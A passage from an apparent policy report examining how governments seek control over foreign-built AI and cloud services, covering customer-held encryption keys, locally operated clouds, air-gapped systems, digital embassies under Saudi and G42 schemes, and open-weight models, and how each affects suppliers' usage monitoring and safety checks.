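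The country still depends on Nvidia for supplies. Switching to AMD or Intel chips would mean rewriting much of the software, and American export controls can delay deliveries, as they did for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Yew and colleagues compare such deals with the oil concessions of the 20th century, in which foreign companies won exclusive rights over land in the producing countries. They recommend measuring how much technology a country acquires. One practical test is whether local staff could keep the centre running without help from Nvidia's engineers.

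Keeping the only copy of data at home is risky, as the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed. A strict localisation rule can prevent a ministry from keeping the foreign backup it would need after such an attack.

### Holding the encryption keys

Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw access at any time. Without the keys, Microsoft can give an American court only unreadable data.

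This protects stored records better than live conversations, because a managed model service has to decrypt each question before the model can answer it. Chips that encrypt memory make it harder for the operator's staff to read the questions, but the ministry would have to ask for those chips.

Encryption keys don't prevent a suspension of service either. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to compensate customers whose data they disclose in breach of European privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the technical controls do not remove American jurisdiction. The promise about suspensions covers only Europe, so a ministry in Kenya, for example, would have to negotiate its own.

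The ministry would also need secure equipment for the keys and people to manage them, and if it lost the keys it would lose the records for good. Automatic filters would keep working because they check the text while it is readable, but human review depends on stored conversations. If an operator encrypted its logs with the ministry's keys, the operator's staff could read them only with the ministry's help.

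### A local company at the controls

In France, two local companies run clouds built on American technology. S3NS, which uses Google's, belongs mostly to the defence and technology group Thales, and Bleu, which uses Microsoft's, is a joint venture of French telecoms and IT firms. Their own employees hold the administrator accounts. Google does not control S3NS's customer data, so an American order to Google for that data should produce little.

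Meinhardt and colleagues call this a jurisdictional "shield", but the Canadian ruling against OVHcloud showed that French ownership alone does not provide one. The local partner must therefore have little to lose in the country making the demand, which rules out many firms big enough to run a cloud.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud offers weaker protection because Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, even though it is separate from the rest of Amazon's cloud and only EU residents operate it.

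In the Gulf, Core42's Sovereign Public Cloud adds G42's control software to Microsoft's Azure. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement says the emirate aims to automate all its government processes and is spending 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) on digital infrastructure, and it presents Core42's cloud as part of that effort. How much protection the arrangement gives depends on who administers the Azure layer. If Microsoft's staff do, it is closer to customer-held keys than to S3NS.

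The foreign company keeps its power over the software. If Google stopped supplying updates, S3NS's cloud might run for some time, but with unpatched security holes. Such clouds also cost more and are harder to operate, though Meinhardt and colleagues give no prices.

The local company takes over safety checks along with the administrator accounts. In China, for example, Western Cloud Data applies its own usage policy in the Amazon region it runs. A local operator can be stricter than the American company, and it will understand local languages and law better. But an operator is less likely to object to the government misusing the service if the government is its owner or main customer.

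### Cutting the connection

A customer can go further and disconnect the system from the supplier's network, or from the internet. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell such "air-gapped" systems, mostly for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. In Malaysia, the local company DNeX runs such systems using Google's technology.

A foreign company cannot remotely access a truly disconnected system. If the US Commerce Department ordered the withdrawal of a model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026, a copy already installed in a disconnected Malaysian system could keep running, unless its software needed regular licence renewals. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that all these systems are as isolated as the name suggests. Many are classified, so outsiders cannot check.

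A customer that isolates its system loses some convenience and speed, because staff have to bring in each update by hand and the models fall behind those on the connected cloud. The customer also needs security-cleared engineers on site, and must still get spare parts and new chips from abroad.

Disconnecting a system from its owner weakens monitoring more than the owner's other controls. Filters installed with the model still block individual answers, but no employee of Google or Microsoft sees the flagged conversations, and nobody abroad can notice a pattern spread over many accounts. In the Israeli case Microsoft could see how much storage its customer used, which it could not have done on a disconnected system. Such a system would help a government protect its hospitals from a foreign shutdown, but it would also help a government search its critics' messages without interference.

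### Buying from rivals

Kenya has dealings with Oracle, Amazon and Huawei, so no single supplier's home government could stop all its cloud services with one order. Buying from rivals also strengthens a government's bargaining position if it can actually move its systems between them. But each supplier keeps full control over the part it runs, and the customer pays to connect the systems and train staff on each.

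Customers have a limited choice of independent suppliers. The main rivals to one American cloud are other American clouds, and most smaller "sovereign" companies depend on Nvidia's chips or on foreign models. Meinhardt and colleagues think these companies mainly help customers diversify their dependence. G42 has presented itself as a third option. In February 2026 it signed a framework agreement with two Vietnamese groups, FPT and Viet Thai, to build AI and cloud infrastructure in Vietnam, with a commitment of $1 billion, according to G42 (2026). But if G42 does become an American company, Vietnam will have one more supplier under American jurisdiction.

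Washington can also make mixing suppliers expensive, as G42 found when it scrapped its Huawei equipment. A small African government is less likely to face pressure to drop a supplier, since it isn't trying to buy tens of thousands of chips.

Competition makes usage policies less effective at restraining customers, because a customer who can choose between complete services can pick the one with the most lenient policy.

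### Digital embassies

A digital embassy, or data embassy, is a data centre in one country that holds another country's data under the other country's law. Estonia, which had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, wanted a copy of its most important records abroad. It could not be sure that the Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, would also protect servers, as Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* explains. It therefore signed a separate agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017.

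Under an agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, Estonia owns the equipment in its e-embassy and Luxembourg provides the premises. Luxembourg officials, including judges and police officers, may not enter the premises or see the data without Estonia's approval, according to Euronews (2019). Monaco opened its own e-embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

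These two embassies are mainly insurance against disaster. Gulf governments and companies now want to use the idea to sell computing power to countries that lack the electricity, water or money for large data centres. Bahrain passed a law for this in 2018. It lets foreign law apply to cloud services in the country, but the authorities have to approve each provider, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026).

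#### Saudi Arabia's draft law

Saudi Arabia published its draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. The draft provides for three kinds of hub, each of which is a data centre or a physically separate part of one (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025; CMS, *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, 2025).

| Hub | Who runs it | Whose data it holds | Governing law | Agreement between states |
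|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | Its own | That government's | Required |
| Extended | A company | Its own or its subscribers' | The partner country's | Required |
| Virtual | A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia | Its customers' | The customer's home country's, if Saudi Arabia has approved that country | Not necessarily |

Suppose Saudi Arabia enacted the law and approved Kenya, and the ministry put its chatbot in a virtual hub. A Kenyan court could then order the Saudi provider to delete a citizen's records, and Saudi authorities would help enforce the order. This would solve a problem for Kenya, whose courts have little power over copies on servers abroad.

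According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers could end any arrangement on grounds of national security or sovereignty. The guest's privileges would then continue for an agreed period or for up to 120 days, depending on the type of hub. Some ministries would struggle to move a large system in 120 days.

The law was not in force in January 2026, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026), and was still a draft in August. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that analysts expected it to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted American chips. Exporters still need an American licence to send those chips there.

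#### G42's framework

In January 2026, G42 launched a framework called Digital Embassies and a set of technical controls called Greenshield (G42, 2026). Governments would first agree whose law applies. Core42 would then enforce that law on computing clusters in the Emirates, Europe and North America by controlling logins, data handling and audit records. Microsoft's cloud would supply part of the infrastructure.

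G42's announcement names no government that has signed up. That month the Emirates and India agreed only to explore digital embassies, and the Indian official Misri said a regulatory framework might be necessary, according to LatestLY's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing digital embassies*. The only digital embassy agreements between governments known to be in force are Luxembourg's two, and neither was written for a public AI service.

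A digital embassy limits the powers of the host state but not those of the company that runs the servers. The Emirates could promise never to inspect Kenyan data in Abu Dhabi, but that promise would not bind an American court. If G42 became an American company, or if Microsoft controlled part of the system, the court could send its order to that company. A cluster in the United States would also be under American territorial authority, which only Washington could agree to limit.

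Nighat (2026) makes a similar objection in *Data embassies*. Even Estonia's embassy depended on foreign companies, including Microsoft and Dell EMC, and the Saudi plans depend on Nvidia, Google and Oracle. She also doubts that many poorer countries have the decades of digital government that made Estonia's copy useful, or enough trust in their hosts. The Gulf has become a weaker choice for a disaster backup since Iran began attacking its data centres.

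Safety checks could be missed when a hub moves from one legal system to another. A hub that leaves Saudi law for Kenyan law would come under Kenya's data protection rules, but Kenya has, for now, no rules on testing the model. In May 2026 the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* recommended that agreements provide for independent audits, AI safety evaluations suited to the sensitivity of the work, a log of every request for access by the host state, and a tested plan for leaving. These terms would strengthen the checks, but governments do not have to adopt them.

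### Open-weight models

If a ministry runs Qwen on its own servers, neither Alibaba nor the cloud companies can control how it uses the model. A foreign company can enforce a usage policy only if it can find out about breaches, and in this case it normally cannot. This is the strongest objection to the idea that ownership of infrastructure decides how AI behaves abroad.

The objection is weaker for customers without their own machines. A ministry that runs Qwen on Oracle's servers avoids Alibaba's monitoring, but it has to follow Oracle's usage policy and could lose access to the servers.

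Even a ministry with its own servers faces some limits from outside:

- It needs chips. Existing ones keep working, but replacements may depend on an American licence or on a supplier's willingness to sell.
- It needs updates. Alibaba could keep later versions closed or change their licence.
- Kenyan law applies to the ministry and the building. A court can order the ministry to stop using the model, whoever made it.
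- It inherits the model's training, including any political refusals.

#### How widely governments use them

No reliable figures exist for the use of open-weight models in the Gulf, Southeast Asia or Africa. They would be hard to collect because developers can count downloads but cannot see how many copies are running or where.

The available evidence covers supply and individual projects. CSET reports that nine of the top ten open models by quality are Chinese. It also links Chinese packages of models and hardware to Malaysia, the Emirates and Kenya. These packages come from firms such as Zhipu AI, which markets them to foreign governments as "sovereign". CSET gives no sales figures, so it is unclear how many governments rely on the packages.

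American models are still common in projects presented as national. Meinhardt and colleagues found that companies around the world mostly build local-language models by adapting American open-weight ones. The local-language developers they cite include Sahabat-AI in Indonesia and Awarri in Nigeria, which developed the N-ATLAS model with the Nigerian government. Nigeria's GovGuide chatbot also uses an American model, Meta's Llama. Chinese models' lead in quality may change this, but it is too early to conclude that they have displaced American ones in these regions.

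A package such as Zhipu's also gives the seller more influence than a plain download does. Someone has to install and repair the hardware, as Huawei's employees did in Zambia, and may need administrator access.

#### What happens to the safety checks

When the ministry uses its own machines, monitoring is left to its own staff. They might do better than a foreign company's reviewers, because they would know Swahili and recognise local frauds. But nobody makes the ministry do this, and a small team that has just spent its budget on chips may well skip it.

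Corrections also reach users more slowly when customers run the model themselves. Anthropic could apply its tighter filter to every Fable 5 user because it runs the model itself. If someone found a weakness in Qwen's safeguards, Alibaba could release a corrected version, but each customer would have to learn of it and install it. Someone who wanted to exploit the weakness could keep the old copy.

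Open weights give an honest ministry more freedom but more work. They also let a government use AI in ways a foreign company might object to. If a Kenyan police unit ran an open-weight model and relied on the national security exemption, the main remaining check would be a court, which could act only if it learned that the system existed.
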